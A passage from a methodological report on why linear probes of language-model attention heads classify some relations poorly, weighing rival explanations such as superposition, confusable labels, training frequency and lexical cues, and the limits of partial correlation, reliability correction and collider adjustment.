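These checks need only the published data or a rerun of the original code:

- Plot every variable. If the values form two clusters or pile up at zero, replace them with two categories and recalculate the correlation. If it barely changes, the evidence is a comparison of two groups.
- Find out how the database stores each relation, including reverse statements, and in which direction the researchers counted.
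- Look for a case in which the measure and the concept disagree, such as "country", which has few objects but a broad meaning.
- Ask for the confusion matrix, and recalculate the scores with similar labels merged.
- Repeat the correlation with another reasonable outcome, such as recall.
- Read some of the answers that count as correct, particularly where a score is perfect, and compare the score with that of a method that always gives the most common answer.
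- Check that the model takes each name to mean the intended entity.

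## List the rival explanations and how each produces the pattern

Better measurements would not explain why some relations are harder to probe than others. Popovič and Färber offer three reasons, and research on related tasks suggests several more. To make the assumptions behind each reason visible, the chains below trace it from a property of the data to the probe's precision. They cover relations with low precision, such as "spouse" or "part of".

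| Explanation | Chain |
|---|---|
| Generic relation | broad meaning → the model identifies the relation poorly → the probe has little to read |
| Overlapping directions | several relations link the same two entities → the model represents them in overlapping directions → a linear probe mixes them up, though the model still answers correctly |
| Cues used by the probe | varied wording → few recurring words → the probe has no shortcut |
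| Cues used by the model | varied wording → few recurring words → the model recognises the relation poorly → the probe reads a weak signal |
| Confusable labels | another label in the task has a similar meaning → the probe divides the sentences between them |
| Training frequency | each fact is rare in the training text → the model forms no clear linear representation → the probe fails |
| Subject's representation | the subject's activations fit many relations equally well → no relation stands out |
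| Too few examples | varied sentences → five examples cover little of the variety → the probe learns an incomplete rule |

### How each explanation accounts for the three correlations

An explanation should account for three signs: precision falls with answer-set size, falls with connectedness and rises with lexical similarity.

A generic relation can link many kinds of things, so it has many objects. Two things linked by a generic relation often have a more specific relation too, which raises connectedness. For example, a province is both part of a country and located in it. Writers also express a generic relation in many ways, so its sentences share few words. This explanation predicts the correct sign for all three correlations, but it fits some relations better than others. "Part of" is vague, but "mother" has a specific meaning and almost equally low precision.

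Lexical cues also produce all three signs. For the relation "crosses", Popovič and Färber found that the words "crosses" and "bridge" both pushed their probe towards the correct label. "Bridge" is only a cue, since a sentence can mention a bridge without saying what it crosses. Relations with few objects tend to belong to one subject area with its own vocabulary. Family relations have high connectedness and share words such as "wife" and "son", so those words are poor cues for telling them apart. The correlations are the same whether the probe or the model depends on the cue. If only the probe depends on it, the model would still recognise the relation in a sentence without the word "bridge", and a better probe could too, but if the model depends on it, no probe could. Tracing the probe's decision back to "bridge" doesn't separate these cases, because the word matters in both.

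The confusable-labels explanation has some direct support. *Learning to Decouple Relations*, a 2020 paper on the same sixteen relations, reports that two earlier classifiers most often confused "mother", "spouse" and "child" with each other. A version of its own system that wasn't told which words were the entities was the worst at separating them. *Exploring Task Difficulty for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2021) used those three relations as a hard task and "crosses", "constellation" and "military rank" as an easy one. With one training sentence per relation, existing methods were much less accurate on the hard task. Those methods were classifiers built for the task, not probes of a fixed model's attention heads, so the difficulty isn't specific to probing. But the two tasks differed in both the relations and the labels they competed with, so the comparison cannot show whether "mother"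 would be easy to identify among unrelated labels.

If similar labels are the cause, the correlations may come from the choice of these sixteen relations, and a different list might produce different correlations. The three family relations all have very large answer sets because their objects are people. "Mother" and "child" also have high connectedness, largely because each is the reverse of the other and both are labels in the task.

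A shortage of examples most affects relations that can be phrased in many ways. Suppose one relation has two common phrasings and another has twenty, all equally frequent, and a probe recognises only the phrasings in its training sentences. With five random training sentences per relation, it would on average recognise 97% of new sentences for the first relation and 23% for the second. The probe must still label the sentences it doesn't recognise, which lowers precision for the relations it wrongly assigns them to. Generic relations, and relations between people who are connected in several ways, probably have the most varied sentences. In a ten-relation version of the task, accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 31% with one example per relation to 85% with five. The number of examples clearly matters in that range, but these averages don't show whether varied relations would gain the most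 from further examples.

The subject's own activations may also reveal the relation. A star has few likely relations in this list apart from its constellation, and an opera singer's voice type is a prominent fact about the singer. But a person could equally well be the subject of "mother", "child" or "spouse". Subjects of one kind also tend to appear in similar sentences, which raises lexical similarity. An explanation based on the subject's activations is plausible for object decoding, because Rohweder and colleagues found that the prominence of the answer in those activations predicts faithfulness. For relation classification, the evidence is mixed. Popovič and Färber's probes did much worse with only the heads' contributions from the subject's last token, but passing those contributions through the MLP layer raised accuracy from about 65% to between 72% and 74%. That calculation reused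 settings from the model's processing of the whole text, though, so some of the gain may come from other words.

Training frequency could explain the sign of the correlation with answer-set size if we also assume that texts mention the relations equally often. If one relation has 88 objects and another has 370,000, each object of the first would then appear far more often, which may help the model represent it clearly. Merullo and colleagues' correlations make the link from frequency to linear representation plausible. Connectedness is harder to explain by frequency. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, asked language models whether statements from five knowledge bases were true. The models recognised more of the facts about entities with many links, which Sahu and colleagues think is partly because training texts mention such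 entities more often.

If links between two entities also increased with frequency, high connectedness should go with high precision, but Popovič and Färber found the opposite. However, the number of links between a particular pair is a different measure from an entity's total number of links. Frequency could still explain the negative correlation if high connectedness mainly marks relations between individual people or works, most of which are rarely mentioned.

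### How overlapping directions can defeat a linear probe

The superposition explanation makes an unusual claim, that a model can use information that a linear probe cannot read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, explain how this is possible by separating two ideas. *Linear representation* means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

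activations = value₁ × direction₁ + value₂ × direction₂ + …

*Linear accessibility* means that a linear probe can recover each value from that sum. The probe has one weight per activation, so its reading for feature 1 is

reading = value₁ × (weights · direction₁) + value₂ × (weights · direction₂) + …

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. An ideal probe for feature 1 would get 1 from that feature's direction and 0 from all the others. Any nonzero contribution from the others is *interference*.

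Overlap between two directions is harmless by itself. Suppose a model has only two dimensions and represents "married" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "work together" by (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1.25) gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second, so it reads marriage perfectly. Now suppose the model also represents "have a child together" by (0, 1). The probe gets 1.25 from this direction and mistakes shared parenthood for marriage. Changing the weights cannot solve the problem, as the eight possible combinations show:

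| Work together | Have a child together | Activations if unmarried | Activations if married |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| yes | no | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| no | yes | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | (1.6, 1.8) |

The four unmarried points are the corners of a square, and the married point (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, which cannot separate a point inside a square from all four corners, so the probe must get at least one of the eight combinations wrong. For example, a probe that labels a pair "married" whenever the two activations add up to more than 1.2 would find every married pair but also include the unmarried pair at (1, 1). Its precision would be 80% if all combinations were equally common. The two activations still contain the information, because all eight points are different and a lookup table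 would make no mistakes. In three dimensions, the directions could be at right angles and a linear probe would be perfect.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. If both features are usually zero, a simple nonlinear decoder can recover them almost perfectly, but a linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

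### Does this happen in real models?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear probe about 20,000. These rough figures leave out constant factors. The residual stream of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not for the probe.

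The figure for linear probes comes from a result of Garg and colleagues that requires success on every combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) instead derives how many dimensions a linear probe needs to succeed with high probability on a given combination. The same rough arithmetic then gives about 1,400 dimensions. A linear probe should therefore usually work in a model of this size and fail mainly on unlucky combinations. Relations between the same two people could be such a combination if the model gives those relations similar directions.

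Similar directions can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The network gave related words such as "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, and the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. Such overlap might help a probe recognise that two people are family but make it harder for the probe to distinguish how they are related.

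Tests on real activations have found little loss from linear decoding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a linear probe with a nonlinear method on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The nonlinear method, which searches each text's activations for a small set of active features, averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. The tasks involved topics such as news and product reviews, not relations, and didn't test new combinations of familiar features, on which linear probes performed worst in simulations.

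Popovič and Färber suggest that the relations overlap in the residual stream, but their probe reads each attention head's contribution before the model adds the contributions together. Directions that overlap in the sum could be separate in the individual heads. The explanation therefore works only if the relations overlap within the heads' contributions, or in the earlier activations that the heads read.

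### Geometric factual recall

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied overlapping storage in small transformers whose facts they controlled completely. For each relation, they randomly matched every subject with a different object from a shared pool, so a model could not guess the facts from patterns and had to memorise them.

They proved that a transformer with one layer can store all the facts if each subject's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model first represents it, has length

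6 × number of relations × log₂(number of subjects) + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this is 1,153 numbers per subject, for 65,536 facts in total. In the proof, every object has a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding contains the codes of its objects, in one block per relation, and the MLP selects the block for the relation in the question. It does so by applying this formula to each number *v* in a block:

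output = ReLU(*v* − gate) − ReLU(−*v* − gate)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The gate is 0 for the requested relation, so the output is *v*. For every other relation the gate is at least 2, so both terms and the output are 0.

The trained models work in a similar way. They memorised all 16 relations with 128 dimensions, whereas models with subject and object embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the object from the trained embeddings almost perfectly. When Ravfogel and colleagues edited an embedding to switch the object for one relation, the model usually gave the new object for that relation and kept its answers for the others. They then froze the MLP and wrote a new set of random facts into the subject embeddings. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training,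 so the MLP had learned to select facts rather than store them.

Relations interfered with each other when the embeddings were too small. With 48 dimensions, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave an object that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation. A random wrong answer would do this 0.37% of the time. With random embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

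These experiments make interference between a subject's relations a credible mechanism, but they don't reproduce the situation that Popovič and Färber describe. The superposition explanation needs a case in which the model answers correctly and a linear probe fails. In these experiments, both the model and the linear maps succeeded when there were enough dimensions, and the model itself made mistakes when there were too few. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also proposes that interference causes a model's own errors when it combines features. Overlap might therefore be why a model identifies some relations poorly, in which case the first two explanations in the table would partly describe the same process.

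Ravfogel and colleagues also probed three pretrained language models on Wikipedia facts that each model knew. Linear probes of the subject's activations correctly predicted the object's first token 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. This supports the idea that a subject's activations already encode many of its objects, but the evidence is correlational because they ran the interventions only on the small models. Their probes also differed from Popovič and Färber's, which identified relations rather than objects.

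### One variable, two possible roles

Training frequency and shared wording can each be a mediator in one explanation and a confounder in another. Here are the two versions for relations with few objects:

| Variable | As a mediator | As a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Training frequency | few objects → each object appears often → clear representation → high precision | few objects ← frequent discussion → clear representation → high precision |
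| Shared wording | few objects → sentences reuse the same words → useful cues → high precision | few objects ← standard vocabulary → useful cues → high precision |

In the confounder versions, a field settles on a short list of terms, as opera may have done for voice types, because people discuss the field often or because it has a standard vocabulary. The same factor also raises the probe's precision, so shortening the list would not by itself improve the probe.

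Shared wording may also correlate with precision because both depend on how broad the relation's meaning is. A broad relation would be worded in more varied ways, and the model would represent it less precisely, even if wording had no effect on precision.

### Why different causes can give the same correlations

The data cannot show whether training frequency is a mediator or a common cause, because both can produce the same correlations. Suppose that answer-set size has a correlation of −0.94 with training frequency, and frequency has a correlation of 0.95 with precision. If answer-set size affects frequency and frequency affects precision, with linear effects and no other links, the correlation between answer-set size and precision is the product of the two, −0.89. If frequency affects both of the others instead, the correlation is again −0.89. Holding frequency constant reduces it to zero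 in both cases, so adjusting for frequency doesn't distinguish them either.

No amount of passive observation of these variables can distinguish the two causal structures, so statisticians call them *observationally equivalent*. Intervening on answer-set size would distinguish them. Raising it by one standard deviation would lower precision by 0.89 standard deviations if answer-set size affects frequency, but would have no effect on precision if frequency is the common cause of both.

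The data rule out some causal structures. If answer-set size and precision both affected frequency but not each other, and had no common cause, they would be uncorrelated. Background knowledge rules out others. For instance, a probe's precision cannot affect how many objects Wikidata already lists.

Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Just as weighing the filings more precisely would not distinguish them, more observations of the same sixteen relations would not distinguish the rival explanations.

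Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for the general problem that evidence can be compatible with more than one theory. Pierre Duhem, a physicist and philosopher, gave one reason for it in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). An experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. Similarly, a low probe score could be due to the model, the sentences, the labels or the probe's training.

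### Choosing the best explanation from an incomplete list

When the evidence fits several theories, people often accept the one that explains it best. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this *inference to the best explanation* in a 1965 paper of that title. His examples include a detective who concludes that the butler did it because no other explanation of the facts is plausible enough.

It is less clear what makes an explanation best. Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if true. He argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likelihood. Loveliness may mislead here. Superposition is the lovelier explanation because it would connect the probe's errors to a general theory of how networks store information, while confusable labels would attribute them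 to a feature of one test. Yet the evidence that people and earlier classifiers have trouble with these labels is more direct than any evidence that these relations overlap.

Bas van Fraassen raised a more basic objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), which is that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may be missing. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argued from the history of science that this happens regularly. One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which particles from the parent's body produce the same features in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to consider that these features might have a common cause (a confounder, in this report's terms), such as inherited material that produces them in both parent and child.

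The list of eight is probably incomplete too. For example, it leaves out entity order. Popovič and Färber used a different prompt for sentences that mention the object first, and such sentences may be more common for "spouse" than for "constellation". Mixing two prompts would make a relation's activations more varied and could lower precision. Counting the object-first sentences for each relation would be an easy first check.

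Precision depends only on the sentences and their labels, the model's activations, and how the researchers trained and scored the probe. Any missing explanation must act through at least one of these. Experiments that change them one at a time can narrow down where the cause is, even if nobody has yet thought of the correct mechanism.

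## Adjust statistically and see what adjustment cannot settle

Statistical adjustment takes much less work than a new experiment, so researchers usually try it first. It tests whether a property still predicts a probe's precision among relations that are alike in other respects. For example, if answer-set size predicts precision only because relations with few objects also have similar sentences, the correlation should disappear among relations whose sentences are equally similar.

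Except where another source is named, the correlations below are calculations from the scores that Popovič and Färber published, mostly those for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Rank correlation

To calculate a rank correlation, number the relations from 1 to 16 on each of two measures and find the difference *d* between each relation's two ranks. For *n* relations without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

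"Constellation" has the smallest answer set (rank 1) and the highest precision (rank 16), so the rank difference *d* is 15 and *d*² is 225. The sixteen squares sum to 1,288, which gives 1 − 7,728/4,080 = −0.89. Tied relations, such as the eight with zero lexical similarity, each get the average of their ranks, and the ordinary correlation formula is then applied to the ranks. Ranks suit these data because answer-set sizes run from 88 to 1.7 million, and a few huge values would dominate a correlation computed on the raw values.

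These are all the rank correlations among the four measures:

| | Precision | Answer-set size | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set size | −0.89 | | |
| Entity connectedness | −0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Lexical similarity | 0.84 | −0.82 | −0.81 |

The three properties predict each other almost as well as they predict precision. Statisticians call this collinearity, and it makes separating the properties difficult.

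### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how two variables correlate when a third is held fixed. In effect, it predicts both variables from the third and correlates the prediction errors. With *x* and *y* as the variables of interest and *z* as the control, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between *x* and *y*, and the other r terms are defined the same way. For answer-set size and precision, with lexical similarity as the control, the numerator is −0.894 − (−0.823 × 0.836) = −0.206 and the denominator is 0.312, so the partial correlation is −0.66.

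To control for connectedness as well, apply the same formula again to the partial correlations from the first round. The result for answer-set size is −0.53. An approximate 95% interval comes from a transformation that makes the sampling error nearly the same for correlations of every size:

atanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3 − number of controls)

Converting both ends back with tanh gives these intervals:

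| Property | Correlation with precision | With the other two held fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set size | −0.89 | −0.53 | −0.83 to 0.00 |
| Entity connectedness | −0.84 | −0.22 | −0.67 to 0.35 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.84 | 0.31 | −0.27 to 0.72 |

Answer-set size still has the strongest correlation, but its interval reaches zero and overlaps heavily with the interval for connectedness. The correlation for answer-set size is −0.32 in the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, −0.55 in the 3-billion one and −0.23 in Qwen3. It is negative in all four models.

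### How little information is left

The variance inflation factor measures how much collinearity increases the uncertainty of an estimate:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Connectedness and lexical similarity together predict 78% of the variation in answer-set size (R² = 0.78), which gives a variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), of 4.5. The margin of error for the separate contribution of answer-set size is therefore about √4.5, or 2.1, times as wide as it would be if the three properties were unrelated. The factors for connectedness and lexical similarity are 4.3 and 3.6.

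The other properties leave only 22% of the variation in the answer-set size ranks unexplained, and about half of that comes from two relations. "Voice type", a relation about singers, has far fewer objects than expected from its connectedness and lexical similarity, and "follows" has far more. Without "voice type", the simple correlation between answer-set size and precision is still −0.88, but the partial correlation weakens from −0.53 to −0.35, close to the −0.32 for connectedness. The apparent advantage of answer-set size over connectedness as a predictor therefore depends largely on this one relation.

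### Splitting the relations and leaving some out

Stratification is a simpler form of adjustment that splits the relations into groups alike in one respect and compares relations within each group. Of the sixteen relations, eight have a lexical similarity score of zero and eight score above zero. The correlation between answer-set size and precision is −0.50 in the zero group and −0.64 in the other. The matching signs suggest that answer-set size predicts some of the variation in precision that the split does not. But with eight relations per group, the intervals are −0.89 to 0.32 and −0.93 to 0.11. Both include zero, so neither result is firm.

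For connectedness, the correlations are −0.67 in the zero group and −0.02 in the other. The second figure is weak evidence against connectedness because all the connectedness values in that group lie between 1.000 and 1.085, and stratification can only compare relations that differ within a group.

Splitting a continuous measure into groups also leaves differences within each group. Among the eight relations with nonzero lexical similarity, for example, the highest score is seven times the lowest. Yu, Zoh and colleagues warn in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) that coarse categories act like additional measurement error, so a researcher may appear to have controlled for a variable without having done so.

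Leaving out relations can test whether a few of them create the pattern. The obvious candidates are "mother", "child" and "spouse", which the probe may confuse with each other. Without these three, the correlations with precision are −0.91 for answer-set size, −0.74 for connectedness and 0.79 for lexical similarity, so low scores for the family relations don't produce the overall pattern. Leaving out these relations doesn't fully remove the effect of their labels, because the probe could still assign those labels to sentences about other relations.

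Without the family relations, the partial correlation for answer-set size strengthens to −0.73 (interval −0.92 to −0.22), and the one for connectedness changes sign, to 0.15. Leaving out "voice type" instead gives −0.35 for answer-set size. There is a reasonable argument for excluding the family relations, and a researcher could report the −0.73 as good evidence for answer-set size. But researchers who choose exclusions after seeing the scores can get a strong or a weak result from the same table, so they should decide on exclusions in advance or report all the versions they tried.

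### How many relations a study needs

A study can reliably detect a correlation if it would find a statistically significant result at least 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold. The number of relations this requires is approximately:

*n* = (2.8 / atanh(*r*))² + 3 + number of controls

A study with sixteen relations can detect a simple correlation of about 0.65 or more, or a partial correlation of about 0.69 or more with two controls. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 relations if it is simple and about 87 if it is partial with two controls. The original correlations, all above 0.8, are easily large enough to detect with sixteen relations, but the partial correlations are too small. The weak results for connectedness and lexical similarity are therefore poor evidence that these properties have no effect.

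Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With sixteen relations and two controls, a partial correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.53. If the true value were 0.3, every significant estimate with the correct sign would overstate it by more than 75%.

FewRel's training and validation sets together contain 80 relations. With two control variables, a study of all 80 could reliably detect a partial correlation of about 0.31. It would need to keep the number and similarity of competing labels comparable across relations. It would also have the problems below, which more data cannot solve.

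### A badly measured confounder

Adjustment removes a confounder's influence only as far as the researcher has measured it accurately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools have a correlation of 0.49, because hot weather increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. But controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a statistically significant partial correlation of 0.33, from which a researcher could wrongly conclude that ice cream contributes to the deaths.

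The ratings in this example have a reliability of 0.4, so 40% of their variation reflects the real temperature and the rest is noise. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious correlation in 92% of the runs.

A larger sample makes such errors more likely, because it measures the remaining bias more precisely. In other scenarios with a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate, which should have been 5%, ranged from 12% in a study of 30 people to 76% in a study of 30,000 people with weaker correlations. Adding relations to a probing study would likewise narrow the interval, but it might still be centred on the wrong value.

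When a confounder has only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. A simple way to do this here is to divide each correlation involving lexical similarity by the square root of its assumed reliability, then recalculate the partial correlation. With lexical similarity as the only control, the results for answer-set size and precision are:

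| Assumed reliability of lexical similarity | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.66 |
| 0.90 | −0.55 |
| 0.80 | −0.25 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 |

A reliability of 0.8 is conventionally considered good for a psychological questionnaire, but correcting lexical similarity for that reliability would remove most of the partial correlation. The true reliability of lexical similarity is unknown, and the correction assumes random noise, which does not describe the measure's floor at zero. The table therefore does not give a corrected estimate, but it shows how much the adjusted result depends on measuring wording almost perfectly.

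Differences in reliability can also determine which of several collinear properties seems to matter. Yu and colleagues discuss research on whether muscle size or muscle strength helps people live longer. Strength predicted mortality after adjustment for size, but size did not predict it after adjustment for strength. Since size and strength are highly correlated, this result could arise because researchers measured strength more reliably, even if size had the larger effect. Answer-set size has a similar advantage over lexical similarity because it differs for every relation, while half of the relations share the same lexical similarity value.

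Two properties could both keep a significant partial correlation in a larger study without being separate causes. Answer-set size and connectedness could both be rough measures of how broad a relation is, each capturing some of the breadth that the other misses. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often this leads to a false claim of two distinct causes. With 300 observations, the error rate exceeds 65% if both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and the underlying variable has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.

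### Adjusting for a mediator

Shared wording may mediate the effect of answer-set size on precision. If it does, adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, call such a variable a bad control. They add that adjusting for something the mediator influences is also harmful, because it partly holds the mediator fixed. Lexical similarity is only a rough measure of the cues in the sentences, but adjusting for it could still cause this problem.

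Whether to adjust for wording therefore depends on the causal structure. If wording is a confounder and nothing else interferes, the adjusted −0.66 is the better guide to the effect of answer-set size. If wording is a mediator, the unadjusted −0.89 describes the total effect, and −0.66 covers only the part that doesn't pass through wording.

### Adjusting for a collider

Adjustment can also create a correlation. Cinelli and colleagues describe a case in which the supposed cause and an unmeasured variable that affects the outcome both influence the control. The number of attention heads that a probe relies on could be such a control. Suppose that a large answer set makes the probe rely on more heads, while clearly worded sentences make it rely on fewer and also raise its precision. Among relations for which the probe relies on the same number of heads, those with large answer sets would then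 tend to have clearer sentences, which offset the effect of the answer set on the number of heads. Because clearer sentences also raise precision, adjusting for the number of heads would tend to link large answer sets with higher precision.

To calculate the size of this effect in a simple case, suppose answer-set size and clarity are unrelated and each accounts for a third of the variation in the number of heads, with noise accounting for the rest. The correlations with the number of heads are then 0.577 for answer-set size and −0.577 for clarity. The partial correlation between answer-set size and clarity, given the number of heads, is (0 + 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.5. Because clarity raises precision, adjusting for the number of heads would make large answer sets look better for the probe than they are, and could hide a real harmful effect or reverse its sign.

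A collider can even come before the supposed cause. Cinelli and colleagues give an example in which one hidden variable affects the control and the supposed cause, while another affects the control and the outcome. Adjusting for the control links the two hidden variables and biases an estimate that was correct without the adjustment. A variable is therefore not a safe control just because its value was fixed before the probe was trained. Researchers need to draw the causal structure they assume and use it to justify each control.

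Some confounders are missing from the data. Popovič and Färber had no counts of how often each fact appears in the models' training text, so no calculation on their data can adjust for training frequency. König and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot show that no confounding remains. In their example, newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly tuned training data to resemble benchmark tasks. A comparison of published models cannot adjust for the training data if developers do not disclose what it contains.

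### A study with better controls

Rohweder and colleagues used adjustment under more favourable conditions in their October 2026 study of LREs. They tested whether they could predict an LRE's faithfulness without using the relation.

For each subject, such as a country or person, they gave the model the neutral text "{} is known for" with the subject's name filled in. They took the subject's activations from layer 17 and multiplied them by average slopes, as in an LRE, but calculated the slopes from other subjects of the same type under the same neutral text. One version of the method, which produced the main result, first subtracts the activations of those other subjects. The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues call this readout an entity lens. A relation scores well if the model's answer to the relation's question is near the top for a typical subject:

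score = −median of log₁₀(rank of the model's answer)

An answer that typically ranks tenth scores −1, and one that typically ranks thousandth scores −3. The readout uses no examples of the relation and no list of objects. The relation matters only afterwards, when it determines which token to look up in the ranking.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B (approximate 95% interval 0.50 to 0.87). The dataset has 47 relations, but Rohweder and colleagues decided in advance to keep only those with named entities as subjects.

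They then adjusted for two other possible predictors. One was cardinality, the average number of subjects that share an object, which ranged from 1 to 189. An LRE can be right more easily if many subjects share the same few answers. The other was the probability the model assigns to each answer token in general, measured after ten short, generic openings. The correlation was 0.76 after adjusting for either one and 0.78 after adjusting for both.

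The correlation rose because the controls were almost unrelated to the lens score, with correlations of 0.09 for cardinality and 0.10 for token probability. Cardinality correlated at 0.36 with faithfulness, so adjusting for it mainly removed variation that the lens was not expected to predict. In Popovič and Färber's data, by contrast, the properties correlate with each other above 0.8, so adjusting for two removes most of the variation in the third.

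Rohweder and colleagues also checked whether one type of subject produced the result, since 11 of the 28 relations are about people. They left out each type in turn, and the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80. The earlier partial correlations vary much more depending on which relations are left out.

The result is weaker on some other models:

| Model | Entity lens | Reading the subject's activations directly |
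|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The last column shows results for the logit lens, a simpler method that converts the subject's activations into token scores without the slopes. It did at least as well as the entity lens on three of the seven models, which makes the evidence for the entity lens in particular less consistent. The results still fit the idea that faithfulness depends on the subject's representation, because the logit lens does not use the relation either.

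The correlation also depended heavily on the wording of the neutral text. On Qwen3 8B Base, the original wording gave only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed unusually large activations at the first position in the text, added a line break before the name, and got 0.66. Other wordings gave between 0.24 and 0.73. The line break had a technical reason, but they looked for one because the first result was low, so the figure for this model is less convincing than the one for OLMo.

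Training frequency remains a possible common cause, since a fact that appears often might be both easy for the model to recall and have a faithful LRE. The number of documents in OLMo's training data that mention the objects correlated with faithfulness at 0.57. Adjusting for token probability doesn't control for training frequency, because a token can be improbable after a generic opening but common in documents about the subject.

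Under the partial-correlation formula, these counts could remove the whole correlation of 0.74 only if they correlated with the lens score at 0.74/0.57, or about 1.3, which is impossible. However, the counts measure frequency imperfectly because they match literal names and miss aliases. If their reliability were below about 0.6, true frequency could still account for the whole correlation.

Cardinality also matters in its own right, because it affects how well the lens predicts an LRE's faithfulness. The LREs for mothers, fathers and chief executives were much less faithful than the lens predicted. These relations each have hundreds of possible answers, which subjects almost never share. The LRE for the gender of a name was much more faithful than predicted, because it only had to choose between two answers. A linear adjustment for cardinality doesn't describe these extremes well, and Rohweder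 and colleagues conclude that the lens works best between them.

They acknowledge that their main result is correlational. It shows that the lens predicts faithfulness, not that an LRE uses the same information as the lens. They also ran a small intervention that recombined parts of different LREs. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* is also correlational. It found that linearity predicts invented answers across 15 relations, but it offers no direct evidence of a causal mechanism.

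### Adjusting for similarity between datasets

A study can avoid some of these problems by using adjustment to answer a more modest question. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used 40 datasets, each covering one kind of error, as in "These dogs likes to jump". They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations for each of 25 language models.

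The probes often worked on kinds of error that they had not been trained on, but they were more accurate on the kind they knew. Li and Kim wanted to know whether this was because some datasets have similar sentences, and whether such similarity could explain the probes' success altogether. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each group of observations its own starting level. Here the groups were the language models:

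accuracy = constant + *b*₁ × difference in sentence length + *b*₂ × word overlap + *b*₃ × similarity of activations + offset for the language model + error

All three kinds of similarity predicted accuracy, but their effects were small. After Li and Kim subtracted those effects, accuracy was still well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. These similarities therefore explain some of the differences in accuracy, but not why the probes work at all. This conclusion doesn't require separating the three measures, so collinearity matters less here than in the comparison of answer-set size, connectedness and lexical similarity.

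Each dataset appears in 79 of the 1,600 combinations, so an unusual dataset affects many observations at once. The regression formula has no offset for datasets, so the individual effects are less certain than the number of combinations suggests. Similarity of activations may also be a mediator. If a language model represents two kinds of error in the same way, their activations could be similar for that reason, and subtracting the effect of similarity would remove part of what the probe is meant to detect. The adjusted accuracy would then be too low, which would make the remaining success more convincing.

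Li and Kim also included a negative control, a test in which the supposed cause is absent. They probed the token just before each sentence became ungrammatical, where there was no error to detect, and accuracy was close to chance. The small differences in accuracy there still correlated with activation similarity, but not with sentence length or word overlap. At least part of the correlation between activation similarity and accuracy must therefore come from something other than grammaticality.

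## Test whether the probe itself produces the result

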